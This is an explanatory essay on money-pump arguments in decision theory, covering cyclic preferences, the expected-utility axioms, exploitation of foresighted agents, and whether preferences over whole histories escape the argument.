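# Money-pump arguments and preferences over whole histories

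## What a money-pump argument is

A money-pump argument is an argument in decision theory, the study of how an agent with given preferences and beliefs ought to choose. Philosophers and economists use it to argue that certain patterns of preference are irrational because anyone who acts on them will, if made the right offers in the right order, pay for something they could have kept for nothing. People who take a holiday pay to leave home and then pay to come back, though they could have stayed for nothing. Nobody thinks them irrational for this, so the pattern of payments alone doesn't show whether someone's preferences are irrational.

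### Preferences, lotteries and trees

In this literature, an agent is whoever makes the choice. An agent who prefers one option to another ranks it higher, all things considered, and so is disposed to choose it when both are available. An agent who is indifferent ranks the two equally, and the usual sign of indifference is that a small improvement to either option makes the agent prefer it. Sometimes an agent cannot rank two options at all. For example, a person who cannot compare an apple with an orange may still be unable to compare them after someone adds a penny to the apple. Decision theorists call this a preferential gap to distinguish it from indifference.

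An outcome is a way things may turn out. A lottery is a set of outcomes with a probability for each, and a sure thing counts as a lottery with one outcome. Theorists represent a sequence of choices as a decision tree, with a square wherever the agent chooses, a circle wherever the result depends on chance, and an outcome at the end of every branch.

### Three swaps, three cents

Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries, and cherries to apples (apple ≻ banana ≻ cherry ≻ apple, where ≻ means "is preferred to"). Such preferences are called cyclic.

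The agent starts with an apple. A dealer offers a cherry in return for the apple and one cent, and the agent accepts because it prefers cherries to apples by more than a cent's worth. The agent then trades the cherry and another cent for a banana, and the banana and a third cent for an apple. It has an apple again, but three cents less. The dealer has his original fruit back and can repeat the trades. A hundred rounds would cost the agent three dollars.

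The amount the agent loses does not matter. As Gustafsson (2022) argues in *Money-Pump Arguments*, a short book defending this kind of reasoning, any payment for something the agent could have kept for free is enough to show irrationality, because the sign of irrationality is the exploitation itself.

Such cycles can arise from preferences that look sensible when each pair is considered separately. In one of Gustafsson's examples, a coffee drinker cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, so in each case she prefers less sugar for the sake of her health. But she can taste the difference between one lump and three, and she prefers the sweeter coffee. She therefore prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one. Majority voting can also produce a cycle. If a third of the voters rank three options A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the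 rest C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Anyone who always sides with the majority will have cyclic preferences too.

### Mr. S. and the department head

*Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I* (Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes, 1955) contains the first published example and credits the idea to Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation. A Mr. S. can become a full professor at $5,000, an associate professor at $5,500 or an assistant professor at $6,000. He prefers full professor to associate because the prestige outweighs the $500 difference in pay, and he prefers associate to assistant for the same reason. But he prefers assistant to full professor, because the $1,000 difference in pay outweighs the difference in rank. The department head, who knows these preferences, charges him $25 to move from assistant to associate and another $25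 to move from associate to full professor. The department head then offers to make him an assistant professor again, since he prefers that to being a full professor.

The story ends there, before Mr. S. has paid to return to his original post, and Gustafsson doubts that its authors were mainly concerned with exploitation. Their stated objection is that Mr. S. cannot choose rationally among his three posts. On their account, a rational choice selects an alternative to which the chooser prefers no other, but whichever post Mr. S. takes, he prefers another. Gustafsson traces the name "money pump" to *Emerging technologies for making decisions* (Edwards, Lindman and Phillips 1965), which appeared ten years after the story.

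The two readings of Mr. S. remain in competition. Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, discusses a version that Gustafsson had published the year before. It drops the department head and has Mr. S. choose once from all three posts. In that version, the lost money only illustrates an existing fault, which is a set of preferences that allows no stable choice. Levy compares this with the philosopher David Lewis's account of Dutch books, which are sets of bets that lose money however events turn out. Lewis held that the point was that someone open to a Dutch book holds two contradictory opinions about the value of the same transaction, not that they might meet a crooked bookmaker.

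Levy rejects the single-choice version. He argues that preferences between the members of each pair do not determine what a person prefers when all three options are available, so Mr. S. might choose the associate professorship from the full set and have no complaint. Levy seems right about this version, since getting from the pairs to the triple requires a further principle that a defender of cycles will not grant. In his book, Gustafsson uses sequences of offers instead. The agent chooses between two options at a time, and it matters a good deal what the agent thinks it is getting at each step.

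### The axioms behind expected utility

Cycles are the best-known target, but Gustafsson aims at a whole theory. According to expected utility theory, a rational agent's preferences fit some assignment of numbers, called utilities, to outcomes, in such a way that the agent ranks lotteries by their average utility. If *u*(*o*) is the utility of outcome *o* and *p*ₓ(*o*) the probability of *o* in lottery X, then the agent ranks X at least as high as Y exactly when

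Σ *u*(*o*) *p*ₓ(*o*) ≥ Σ *u*(*o*) *p*ᵧ(*o*),

where each sum runs over all the outcomes. Give an apple the utility 10, a banana 6 and a cherry 0. An even chance of an apple or a cherry then has an expected utility of 5, and the agent should prefer a banana for certain. No assignment can fit the fruit cycle, since the apple's number would have to be larger than the banana's, the banana's larger than the cherry's, and the cherry's larger than the apple's.

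For lotteries with finitely many possible outcomes, the theory follows from four axioms:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, then it ranks X at least as high as Z.
- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, then it also prefers a given chance of X, with Z otherwise, to the same chance of Y, with Z otherwise.
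- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y in its eyes, and some other gamble between X and Z is worse.

Each axiom excludes preferences that real people report. The preferential gap between the apple and the orange violates completeness, and the fruit cycle violates transitivity. Someone violates independence if he prefers a million dollars for certain to an even chance of three million, but also prefers a one-in-three chance of three million to a two-in-three chance of one million. He may have these preferences because he can avoid the risk of getting nothing in the first pair but not in the second. Yet the second pair is the first pair with a two-in-three chance of getting to play, so independence requires him to rank the options the same way in both. An agent violates continuity if it prefers two candy bars to one, and either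 to sudden death, but won't accept any risk of death, however small, for the second bar.

Gustafsson offers a money pump against violations of each of the first three axioms: completeness, transitivity and independence. His argument for transitivity assumes completeness, and his argument for independence assumes both. A critic who thinks that preferential gaps are harmless can therefore object to all three arguments. For continuity, Gustafsson claims only something close to a money pump, in which the exploiter collects a fixed payment but runs an arbitrarily small risk of having to give something in return.

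### What counts as the outcome

Gustafsson defines a money-pump argument for a requirement of rationality as an argument that agents who violate the requirement, but are otherwise rational, would in some possible situation end up paying for what they could have kept for free, even though they knew in advance which decision problem they faced. He takes the main assumption of all such arguments to be that it is irrational to knowingly pay, in any currency one cares about, for what one could have kept for free. Few people will ever meet the dealer in fruit, but the situation need only be possible, because Gustafsson holds that whether a person is rational cannot depend on whom they happen to meet.

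Most of the later disputes depend on his definition of a final outcome as "a description of the world that captures everything that the agent cares about". The definition doesn't specify how much of the world, or how long a period, the description has to cover. It may describe a state, which is how things are at one moment, such as an apple in the bowl and a certain number of cents in the purse. It may also describe a history, which is a whole course of events from start to end, including the order of the states and the agent's own acts. For example, a history could include having the apple, then the cherry, then the banana, then the apple again, and the three trades made along the way.

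Whether the tips of the decision tree should be single states or whole histories depends on the agent. Suppose someone cares only about what she has in her bowl and purse at nightfall. For her, three swaps differ from no swaps only in leaving her three cents poorer, and she has paid for an apple she already owned. Her neighbour makes the same swaps at the same price, but he enjoys haggling and would happily pay a cent each time for it. For him, an evening of three bargains is a different final outcome from an evening of none, and he could not have had it free by keeping his apple. His preferences are history-indexed, meaning that he ranks whole histories, or ranks acts in light of what came before, whereas she ranks single states.

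The way alternatives are described can hide this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, economists commonly represent alternatives as bundles of goods, each a row of numbers giving the quantity of every good, while philosophers represent them as sentences or propositions about the world. A row of numbers for apples, bananas, cherries and cents omits the order of the swaps unless someone adds it, whereas a proposition can easily include both the quantities and the order.

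Gustafsson recognizes that if an outcome includes information about the choices that led to it, it cannot appear at the end of just any decision tree, and the agent may lack the preferences that his money pumps require. He answers that some preferences about how one reached an outcome, such as an intrinsic dislike of being money-pumped, are themselves irrational. He acknowledges that this restricts what a person may rationally want, and so goes beyond a purely formal theory, which would require only that preferences be consistent with one another.

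### What the pump assumes

The three swaps show that the agent is irrational only if the apple at the end is the same outcome as the apple at the start, apart from the missing cents. The article that introduced Mr. S. contains a way to deny this. Just before his story, Davidson and colleagues consider the objection that a person might reasonably prefer x to y and y to z at one time, and z to x at a later time. They reply that x at the first time is a different alternative from x at the second, so the preferences are not circular. They do not apply this reasoning to Mr. S., and they give no rule for when one may use it. *A confusion about preference orderings*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, makes the assumption explicit. The agent's options must be coarse enough that we can speak of trading one for another, and that its past trades make no difference to whether it now wants the next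 one, a requirement the haggling neighbour does not meet.

The agent must also value what it loses. Gustafsson grants that losing money one does not care to have is not irrational, and he lets the payment take any form, provided that the agent ends up with less of something it values and is otherwise just as before. He also needs the agent to be willing to pay. Someone with cyclic preferences could avoid the pump by refusing to pay even a cent for any improvement. Gustafsson excludes this with the principle that whoever prefers X to Y prefers it by some margin, so that they would still prefer a slightly worse X to Y. If even the smallest coin is too much, the dealer can ask for a small chance of a coin instead. He then gets money only some of the time, but he still risks nothing.

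The agent's preferences must also stay the same from the first offer to the last. If a person trades an apple for a cherry on Monday, then stops liking cherries and pays to reverse the trade on Tuesday, she has changed her mind, which is not a fault in itself. Davidson and colleagues note that because a person makes choices at different times, each choice might reflect a momentary ranking that has nothing wrong with it. Partly for this reason, they treat a preference as a lasting disposition and particular choices only as evidence of it. They would reconsider their verdict on Mr. S. if he turned out to have changed his mind midway. Gustafsson accepts that people may revise their preferences, but he denies that this defends cyclic preferences. He thinks that if an agent has to give up its cyclic preferences to stop losing money, the argument against them has succeeded.

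The last requirement is that the agent know the offers in advance. A farmer who sells a field cheaply to a buyer who has secretly found oil under it loses by the sale, but there may be nothing wrong with his preferences. Gustafsson therefore does not let the exploiter rely on any knowledge that the agent lacks. This condition makes the charge of irrationality fairer but harder to prove, because an agent that foresees the third swap has a reason to stop before reaching it.

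## A traveller with cyclic preferences who sees the offers coming

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the example of someone who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose, and remarked that such a person will waste a lot of time on taxi rides. Yudkowsky (2017) repeats the example in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, an essay that introduces expected utility. The cities form the same kind of cycle as the apple, the banana and the cherry: San Francisco ≻ San Jose ≻ Berkeley ≻ San Francisco. If the traveller knows in advance every offer that a taxi driver will make, however, the simple pump fails, and defenders of the money-pump argument need a better one.

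### Dominated strategies

In Yudkowsky's own example of a cycle, a diner prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. He is about to get a mushroom slice, but he pays a penny to have pineapple instead. He then swaps the pineapple for onion and the onion for mushroom, both at no charge. He ends up with the slice he started with and one penny less. Yudkowsky calls this a dominated strategy, meaning that another strategy does strictly better, in this case refusing every swap. He tells readers who see no harm in a penny changing hands that it can stand for the time the diner spent on the swaps, which nobody gets back.

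The essay's main argument applies the same idea to trades of every kind. Alice has eight apples and one orange. She trades eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples. She ends with five apples and one orange. No single exchange rate fits these trades, because she bought oranges at four apples each and sold them at two and three. If she values apples, she would have done better not to trade. Yudkowsky claims that, in general, when no consistent set of relative values fits a person's trades, some rearrangement of the trades would have left that person with more of one good and no less of any other.

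Yudkowsky makes the same point about a hospital administrator who has $100 million and wants only to save as many lives as possible. If the administrator turns down a cheap way of saving lives and pays for an expensive one, he could save more people by moving the money to the cheaper one. Leaving aside projects too large for the budget, his spending must therefore fit some price per life, even if he never thinks of one. Yudkowsky presents these cases as illustrations of theorems, not proofs.

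In each case, success is measured by what the person ends up with. Alice's strategy is dominated because of the fruit she has after the last trade, and the traveller's because of the city she is in and the money she has left.

### Looking ahead

The traveller starts in San Francisco. The driver will offer her a free ride to Berkeley. If she accepts, he will offer a free ride to San Jose, and if she accepts that too, a ride back to San Francisco for a small fare. If she treats each offer as the last she will get, she takes all three rides and ends up back in San Francisco, having paid the fare.

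In 1986 the philosopher Frederic Schick objected that nobody has to choose without considering the other offers. *A Deluxe Money Pump* (Dougherty 2014) sets out the usual form of this reply. The traveller reasons that she will end up in San Francisco either way, with all her money if she refuses the first offer and with less if she accepts, so she refuses. In *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, a poster on an online forum raises the same difficulty about Gustafsson's book, asking why an agent who can see the whole tree would choose as if each offer were the last.

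Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, work out more exactly what a far-sighted traveller would do. They use backward induction, which means solving a decision tree from its last choice to its first, using the predicted later choices to work out the earlier ones. In San Jose, the traveller would pay the fare, since she prefers San Francisco to San Jose by more than the fare. In Berkeley, she would foresee that riding to San Jose leads to San Francisco with the fare gone, and she would stay because she prefers Berkeley to that. In San Francisco, she can therefore predict that the first ride will leave her in Berkeley, which she prefers. So she accepts the first ride, refuses the second and pays nothing. In the usual reply, she refuses the first ride, which also saves her money but leaves her in a city she likes less than one she could have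 reached for free.

The diner can protect himself in the same way by looking ahead. He pays a penny for the pineapple, which he prefers by more than a penny to the slice he gave up, and then refuses further trades.

Foresight also defeats another pump in Yudkowsky's essay, aimed at people who violate the independence axiom. Such a person prefers a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefers a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. A coin toss decides whether he gets nothing or plays for the prize, and a switch determines whether the prize is the certain million or the 90% gamble. Before the toss, he pays a penny to move the switch to the gamble. If the toss lets him play, he pays another penny to move it back. But if he knows that he will move it back, he has no reason to pay the first penny.

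### A driver who repeats his offers

The traveller escapes because a refusal ends the offers. In *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000), Rabinowicz makes the driver persistent. There are exactly three rounds, and the driver repeats a refused offer in the next round.

In the last round, she will accept whatever he offers, because each ride takes her to a city she prefers to the one she is in. Suppose she is in Berkeley in the second round. If she accepts the ride to San Jose, she will go on to San Francisco and pay the fare. If she refuses, she will take the same ride in the last round and end in San Jose. She prefers San Francisco, even after paying the fare, so she accepts. If she is still in San Francisco in the second round, accepting the ride to Berkeley will lead her on to San Jose, while refusing will mean she takes that ride in the last round and ends in Berkeley. She prefers San Jose,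 so she accepts. In the first round, therefore, accepting will bring her back to San Francisco with the fare paid, and refusing will take her to San Jose. She prefers the first outcome, so she accepts, takes all three rides and pays.

According to backward induction, refusing the first ride is a mistake. To reach that conclusion, the traveller must predict that she would choose perfectly after refusing. Critics of backward induction, among them the economist Ken Binmore, question this prediction, because a person who has just chosen irrationally has some evidence that she may do so again.

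Rabinowicz thought his pump avoided the problem because only the last choice could follow a mistake, and the last choice requires no predictions. Dougherty found an exception in the second-round choice of a traveller who has refused the first ride. Rabinowicz also argued that three rounds are too few to shake the confidence of someone firmly committed to backward induction, who could dismiss one lapse as isolated. Dougherty replied that this leaves out people whose confidence was weak to begin with.

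Gustafsson shows how such doubts can block the pump. Suppose the traveller expects that she would later blunder and end up in Berkeley if she took the first ride, but would end up in San Jose if she refused it. She prefers San Jose, so the rational choice is to refuse. She expects to blunder only if she has already chosen irrationally by taking the ride. Her expectations are therefore unreasonable only if rationality requires people to keep trusting themselves after choosing irrationally, a requirement Gustafsson finds implausible.

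### Paying to stay put

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz avoid the difficulty with a different decision tree, the Upfront Money Pump. The traveller is in San Francisco, and the driver announces three offers. If she accepts one, the offers end.

1. She may pay a small fee and stay in San Francisco.
2. If she refuses to pay, she may have a free ride to San Jose.
3. If she refuses that as well, she may have a free ride to Berkeley.

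If she refuses all three, she stays in San Francisco and keeps her money.

The traveller reasons backward from the last offer, the ride to Berkeley. She would accept it, because she prefers Berkeley to San Francisco. When the driver offers San Jose, she would know that refusing leads to Berkeley, and she would accept because she prefers San Jose to Berkeley. So when he first asks for the fee, she knows that refusing leads to San Jose. She prefers San Francisco to San Jose by more than the fee, so she pays to stay in San Francisco, although she could have stayed for free by refusing all three offers.

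In this tree, every choice that backward induction recommends ends the offers. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz can therefore defend the result without any claim about what the traveller would do after a mistake. They need to assume only that she stays rational, and goes on trusting herself to be rational, for as long as she has made no irrational choice. Their proof is by contradiction:

- Suppose it is rational to refuse the fee. The traveller who refuses has then made no mistake, so she still trusts herself when the driver offers San Jose.
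- Suppose it is also rational to refuse San Jose. She would then expect to choose rationally at the last offer and go to Berkeley. But she prefers San Jose to Berkeley, so refusing San Jose is not rational after all, and she would accept it.
- Refusing the fee therefore takes her to San Jose, which she likes less than San Francisco with the fee paid. So refusing the fee is not rational, which contradicts the first supposition.

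Gustafsson and Rabinowicz say that paying is clearly rational if she expects to end up in San Jose otherwise, and she may well expect that. This is their reply to the worry that paying is irrational too, which would mean she goes wrong whatever she does.

Elga and Gustafsson (2026) make the same restricted assumption in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, which is about attitudes to ambiguity rather than cyclic preferences. An ambiguity-averse person prefers to bet where the chances are known, for instance on an urn in which exactly half the balls are red rather than one with an unknown mixture. Elga and Gustafsson prove that, given some background assumptions, such a person will sometimes prefer one bet to another even though she knows she will stop preferring it once she learns the answer to a certain question, whatever the answer is.

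In their pump, she holds the bet she now prefers, with a small penalty attached. She can accept a further penalty to avoid learning the answer, or she can learn it and then decide whether to swap her bet for the other one. Suppose it is rational to refuse the further penalty. Then she has made no mistake when she learns the answer, so she will choose rationally. Because her own bet carries a penalty, she will swap. But at the outset she prefers her own bet with both penalties to the other bet, so refusing was not rational. She therefore accepts the further penalty, although she could have avoided it and kept her bet by learning the answer and declining to swap. As with the traveller, the proof needs no assumption about how she would behave after an irrational choice.

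### A pump without predictions

Dougherty's argument does not use backward induction. Jones prefers strawberry ice cream to vanilla, chocolate to strawberry, and vanilla to chocolate, and she starts with a pint of each. An ice-cream seller announces three deals. She can trade a pint of vanilla and some money for a pint of strawberry, then a pint of strawberry for a pint of chocolate, then a pint of chocolate for a pint of vanilla. He will offer each deal whether or not she accepts the others.

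The table shows what Jones ends up with, depending on her choices.

| Later deals she accepts | If she accepts the first deal | If she refuses the first deal |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 vanilla, 1 strawberry, 1 chocolate, less money | 2 vanilla, 0 strawberry, 1 chocolate |
| Only strawberry for chocolate | 0 vanilla, 1 strawberry, 2 chocolate, less money | 1 vanilla, 0 strawberry, 2 chocolate |
| Only chocolate for vanilla | 1 vanilla, 2 strawberry, 0 chocolate, less money | 2 vanilla, 1 strawberry, 0 chocolate |
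| Neither | 0 vanilla, 2 strawberry, 1 chocolate, less money | 1 vanilla, 1 strawberry, 1 chocolate |

Whatever Jones does later, accepting the first deal leaves her with one more pint of strawberry, one fewer of vanilla and slightly less money than refusing it would. She prefers that result, so she does better by accepting. Decision theorists call this dominance reasoning. It also applies to the other two deals, so Jones accepts all three and ends up with the ice cream she started with and less money. She can foresee the loss, but this gives her no reason to refuse any particular deal.

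Jones does not have to trust her future self, because accepting is better for her whether she later chooses well or badly. But Dougherty does have to assume that Jones's preference between two flavours does not depend on how many pints she already has, and that her choice about one deal does not cause her choice about another. If accepting the first deal would make her accept the rest, and refusing it would make her refuse the rest, she should compare the top left of the table with the bottom right, and refuse.

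Dougherty argues that the deals are causally independent if her choices leave her preferences unchanged and she always chooses based on those preferences alone. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz object that a choice now could damage her rationality later, and that an irrational person might turn a deal down just because she prefers to accept it.

The need for separate units of each good is a larger limitation here. Dougherty acknowledges that his pump does not apply to indivisible alternatives, and the traveller cannot be in all three cities at once. One could give her a hotel night in each city instead, but her preference for another night in San Jose might well depend on how many she already had. The Upfront Money Pump is the better argument when the alternatives are the cities themselves.

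### Losing money or having a fault

Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, divides the classic argument into two steps and notes that people have disputed both. The first goes from cyclic preferences to exploitation, and the second from exploitation to irrationality. The pumps that work even when the traveller foresees the offers support the first step. Whether exploitation shows irrationality depends on what we accuse the traveller of.

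The accusation may be that the traveller will actually lose something, as Omohundro's remark about wasted taxi rides suggests. Yudkowsky makes a similar point in his essay, where he objects that the diner has defeated his own purposes and recommends consistent preferences because people who have them avoid such losses.

The possibility of exploitation may instead be a sign that something is wrong with her preferences, whether or not anyone ever exploits her. Gustafsson holds this view. He accepts that paying the fee seems rational given her preferences, but he criticises their structure. He does not claim that cycles are likely to have bad effects. Dougherty also takes the losing trades to indicate irrational preferences, and suggests imagining the seller as a kindly old man so that the seller's motives do not distract us. Elga and Gustafsson call vulnerability to money pumps "a mark of irrationality".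 Gustafsson and Rabinowicz take no position in their joint paper, although Rabinowicz had earlier questioned whether exploitability proves irrationality.

The money-pump argument is weak as a prediction that the traveller will lose money. She loses only if she meets a driver who makes these offers and she believes that he will carry them out. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz describe a version in which she pays $1,000,000.02 to stay in San Francisco. The driver announces a sequence of offers whose prices fall by one cent at a time, and she accepts the first because of what she would do if she refused. Her possible loss therefore has no upper limit, but the driver would have to announce more than a hundred million offers. Someone who rarely meets such drivers may lose very little in her life. A small risk of loss is a reason to be cautious about such drivers, but it does not make her preferences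 irrational.

Those who hold that exploitation is only a sign of a fault must say what the fault is. The single-choice version of Mr. S. suggests one possible answer, which needs no exploiter because whichever of the three cities the traveller chooses, she prefers another. Levy objected to that version on the ground that preferences between pairs do not settle a choice among three, and his objection applies to her as well. He adds that she could choose in some other way, such as picking a city at random, and so avoid the dissatisfaction while her preferences between pairs remained cyclic.

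Piper (2014), in *The Money Pump Is Necessarily Diachronic*, objects for a different reason. Piper agrees with Gustafsson that the fault is inconsistency and not financial loss, but argues that a single choice cannot reveal it, because the city the traveller chooses is then the one she most prefers. To be inconsistent, she has to make several choices over time. This argument assumes that a person's preferences are whatever her choices reveal, a theory that Piper elsewhere gives reasons to reject. If preferences are lasting dispositions, the traveller can have all three preferences before she has chosen anything. Levy's objection is more serious because it applies on either view of preference.

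The Upfront Money Pump partly avoids Levy's objection because the traveller never has to rank three cities at once. All three are still on the tree when the driver asks for the fee, but she knows that she would not go on to Berkeley, so she only has to compare San Francisco, with the fee paid, and San Jose. She pays to avoid her own next choice. The underlying fault is more plausibly that her preferences stop her from keeping what she has without paying, even though nobody deceives or forces her.

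Gustafsson can generalize from this one situation only by relying on his principle that a person's rationality cannot depend on whom she happens to meet. Someone who thinks preferences need only serve her in the life she is likely to lead will reject this principle.

There is also a difficulty about which payments count as a sign. The philosopher John Cantwell devised a pump in which the traveller first chooses one of three pairs:

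- San Francisco for a fee, or San Jose for free
- San Jose for a fee, or Berkeley for free
- Berkeley for a fee, or San Francisco for free

Whichever pair she chooses, she then takes the city that carries a fee, although another pair offered it for free. But she may have started in San Francisco and ended in Berkeley, which she prefers even after paying. Gustafsson does not count this as exploitation, because it is not clear that anyone has profited at her expense. To the objection that irrationality should not depend on whether anyone profits, he replies that without this restriction the argument would also imply that clearly rational people are irrational in some cases with infinitely many offers. The reply is reasonable, but it means that he cannot treat every needless payment as evidence of a fault. Elga and Gustafsson acknowledge a related gap, since anyone who treats money pumps as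 a mark of irrationality must also show that suitable preferences are safe from them. Gustafsson argues in his book that agents who follow expected utility theory and use foresight are safe, even when the offers never end.

### When only the cities matter

Suppose the traveller's final outcomes include only the city she ends up in and the money she has left. Her fee then buys nothing she values, since she already had San Francisco for free. Knowing the offers in advance does not help her, and a short-sighted traveller would escape the Upfront Money Pump. She would see no point in paying to stay, would refuse San Jose because she prefers San Francisco, and would end up in Berkeley with all her money. But she would lose money to the driver who offers the three rides in a circle. A traveller who resolved to refuse every offer and kept to it would avoid both losses, but she would have to turn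 down the ride to Berkeley against her own preference.

Foresight therefore does not protect cyclic preferences among the cities themselves from the money-pump argument. The argument does not apply to the commuter in Armstrong's *Consistencies as meta-preferences*, who lives in Berkeley, works in San Francisco and likes to spend weekends in San Jose, because the commuter wants to make the round trip.

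## A traveller who pays to go to Paris and pays to come home

A passenger buys a flight to Paris for $200, spends a day there, and buys a flight home for another $200. She is back where she started with $400 less. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) imagines the airline saying, "Aha, I money pumped you!" The passenger isn't worried, because she wanted to go to Paris for a bit and then come home.

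Grace tells the story while setting out an argument by the AI researcher Rohin Shah, who holds that any behaviour fits the maximization of some utility function. She disputes what people infer from this, because she thinks an agent's actual preferences matter as well as its behaviour. But she accepts the point about the passenger, which is that rationality does not require people to want particular things, or to divide the world into particular small units and care about each one separately.

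Armstrong makes the same point with a commuter who travels between three cities. When he leaves work, the commuter prefers Berkeley, where he lives, to San Francisco. On Friday evening he prefers San Jose to Berkeley, and on Monday morning he prefers San Francisco to San Jose. Without the days and times, these preferences are the same as those of Omohundro's traveller, so a driver who knew only where the two went and what they paid could not tell them apart.

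### Why the airline has no case

Gustafsson's argument relies on what he calls a souring, a version of an option that is certainly worse in some respect the agent cares about and otherwise the same. For example, having an apple and one cent less is a souring of having the apple. According to Gustafsson, it is irrational for an agent to end up with a souring if they knew all the offers in advance, prefer the unsoured version, and could have had it by refusing every offer.

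If the passenger had declined the airline's offers, she would have had three days at home and kept all her money. Instead she had a day in Paris between two days at home, and $400 less. This outcome is not a souring of staying at home, because it also includes a day in Paris, and she does not prefer staying at home to it. Gustafsson's principle therefore does not apply to her, and she can accept the principle without exception and still buy both tickets.

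The passenger cannot prefer Paris to home and home to Paris at the same time. The airline might answer that she revealed both preferences by paying to exchange home for Paris and then Paris for home. But on Gustafsson's definition, a person who prefers X to Y ranks X at least as high as Y and does not rank Y at least as high as X, so if she prefers Paris to home, she does not prefer home to Paris. A cycle of preferences among three cities involves no such immediate contradiction, which is why Gustafsson needs a money pump to argue against it.

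So either the passenger changed her mind between the two flights, or she was comparing different things each time. The second explanation is more natural. She preferred to be in Paris on Tuesday and at home on Wednesday, and she had both preferences before she left.

### Places, dates and whole histories

A person may rank states regardless of when they occur, states at particular times, or whole histories. To see which of these rankings the return trip requires, let H stand for a day at home and P for a day in Paris. The traveller has three days and spends the first at home, so the four possible histories are HHH, HPH, HHP and HPP.

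Suppose first that a day at home is worth *h* to her and a day in Paris is worth *p*, regardless of the date, and that she adds up the days. The return trip HPH is then worth 2*h* + *p*. If she likes Paris better, HPP is worth more, because it replaces the last day at home with another day in Paris. If she likes home better, HHH is worth more. If she likes them equally, she saves the fares by staying at home. So someone who values places in this way never has a reason to buy both tickets.

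She does have a reason to pay for both trips if the value of a place depends on the day. Suppose an exhibition in Paris is open only on the second day, and she has to work at home on the third. Including the fares, Paris is worth 5 more than home on the second day and 8 less on the third. Counting each day at home as zero, HPH is worth 5, HHH 0, HPP −3 and HHP −8. The return trip ranks highest, and each total is still a sum of daily values, so she only needs preferences about states at particular times. The same is true of the commuter, who wants to be at his desk on Monday morning and in San Jose on Saturday.

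fbacus, a commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *A confusion about preference orderings*, gives an example in which the payments never stop. Someone likes to wear a green shirt at weekends and a red one on weekdays, and pays a dollar to swap shirts every Saturday and every Monday. This costs about $104 a year, and the same two shirts keep coming back. But each dollar buys the shirt the wearer wants for the coming days. Preferring one state to another at one time, as fbacus says, does not rationally commit anyone to the same preference at another time.

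Yudkowsky allows for this in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, although the essay warns against circular preferences. He writes that "you can prefer some particular apples to other particular apples", and does not claim to have proved that all apples have the same utility. His Alice starts with eight apples and ends up with five after her trades, but she may have done well if the eight were hard and the five were ripe. Yudkowsky asks only that, once she has settled which things she prefers, she doesn't trade in a way that needlessly loses some of them. Likewise, a traveller can value a Wednesday at home more than a Tuesday at home.

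Some goals cannot be expressed as preferences over states, even dated ones. In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), the AI researcher Richard Ngo imagines an author who wants her book to find a reader in each of the next thousand years. The state of the world at any single moment does not contain enough information to show whether she has succeeded, because records of earlier readings may be missing or forged. Shah suggested to Ngo the example of a musician who wants to play a great song in its entirety. The musician would not be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely believing that he had played the rest.

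### A ranking that no daily values fit

A small change to the Paris trip produces a preference of this kind. The exhibition is still open only on the second day, but the traveller no longer has to work on the third, so going to Paris that day would only waste a little money. However, she lives with her elderly father, who can manage alone for one day but not for two in a row. The right-hand column of the table gives her new values, with the fares included, and the middle column repeats the earlier ones.

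| History | Earlier values, summed day by day | Values when her father needs her |
|---|---|---|
| HPH | 5 | 5 |
| HHH | 0 | 0 |
| HHP | −8 | −2 |
| HPP | −3 | −10 |

No assignment of values to the separate days produces the right-hand column. Let *h*₂ and *p*₂ be the values of spending the second day at home and in Paris. HPH and HHH differ only on the second day, so if the totals were sums,

*p*₂ − *h*₂ = HPH − HHH = 5 − 0 = 5.

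HPP and HHP also differ only on the second day, so

*p*₂ − *h*₂ = HPP − HHP = −10 − (−2) = −8.

The same difference cannot be both 5 and −8. In the middle column, it is 5 both times.

The mismatch does not depend on the exact numbers. She prefers HPH to HHH, so any sum of daily values would have to give Paris a higher value than home on the second day. She also prefers HHP to HPP, so it would have to give Paris a lower value than home on the same day. Counting the fares separately does not help. HPP and HHP each involve one flight, so the second equation stays the same. HPH involves two flights and HHH none, so the value of the second day in Paris would have to exceed that of a day at home by 5 plus both fares, which makes the mismatch larger.

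We could restore the sum by describing the days more fully. "In Paris, with her father alone for a second day" is a different state from "in Paris, with her father alone for the first day", and each could have its own value. But if a day's description can include as much of the past as we like, we can put the whole history into the description of the last day and assign all the value there. Every ranking of histories can then be written as a sum. So the claim that outcomes are modular, meaning that a history is worth the sum of its moments, excludes no ranking unless we first limit what counts as part of a moment. In this example, a moment includes only where the traveller is and what day it is.

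Her preferences are otherwise orderly. The numbers rank any two of the four histories, so the ranking is complete, and it is transitive because the order of numbers is. It also extends to risky choices. Suppose there is a probability *q* that a strike will cancel her flight home and keep her in Paris for the third day. The expected utility of going on the second day is

5(1 − *q*) − 10*q* = 5 − 15*q*.

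Staying at home is worth 0, so she should go if the probability of a strike is less than one in three. If she ranks every lottery over the four histories in this way, her preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity.

Independence allows the value of her second day to depend on what happens on the third. It applies to the branches of a lottery, only one of which will occur. If the strike happens, for example, the history without a strike does not. The days of a single history all occur, and none of the axioms restricts how their values combine, so the axioms do not require modular outcomes.

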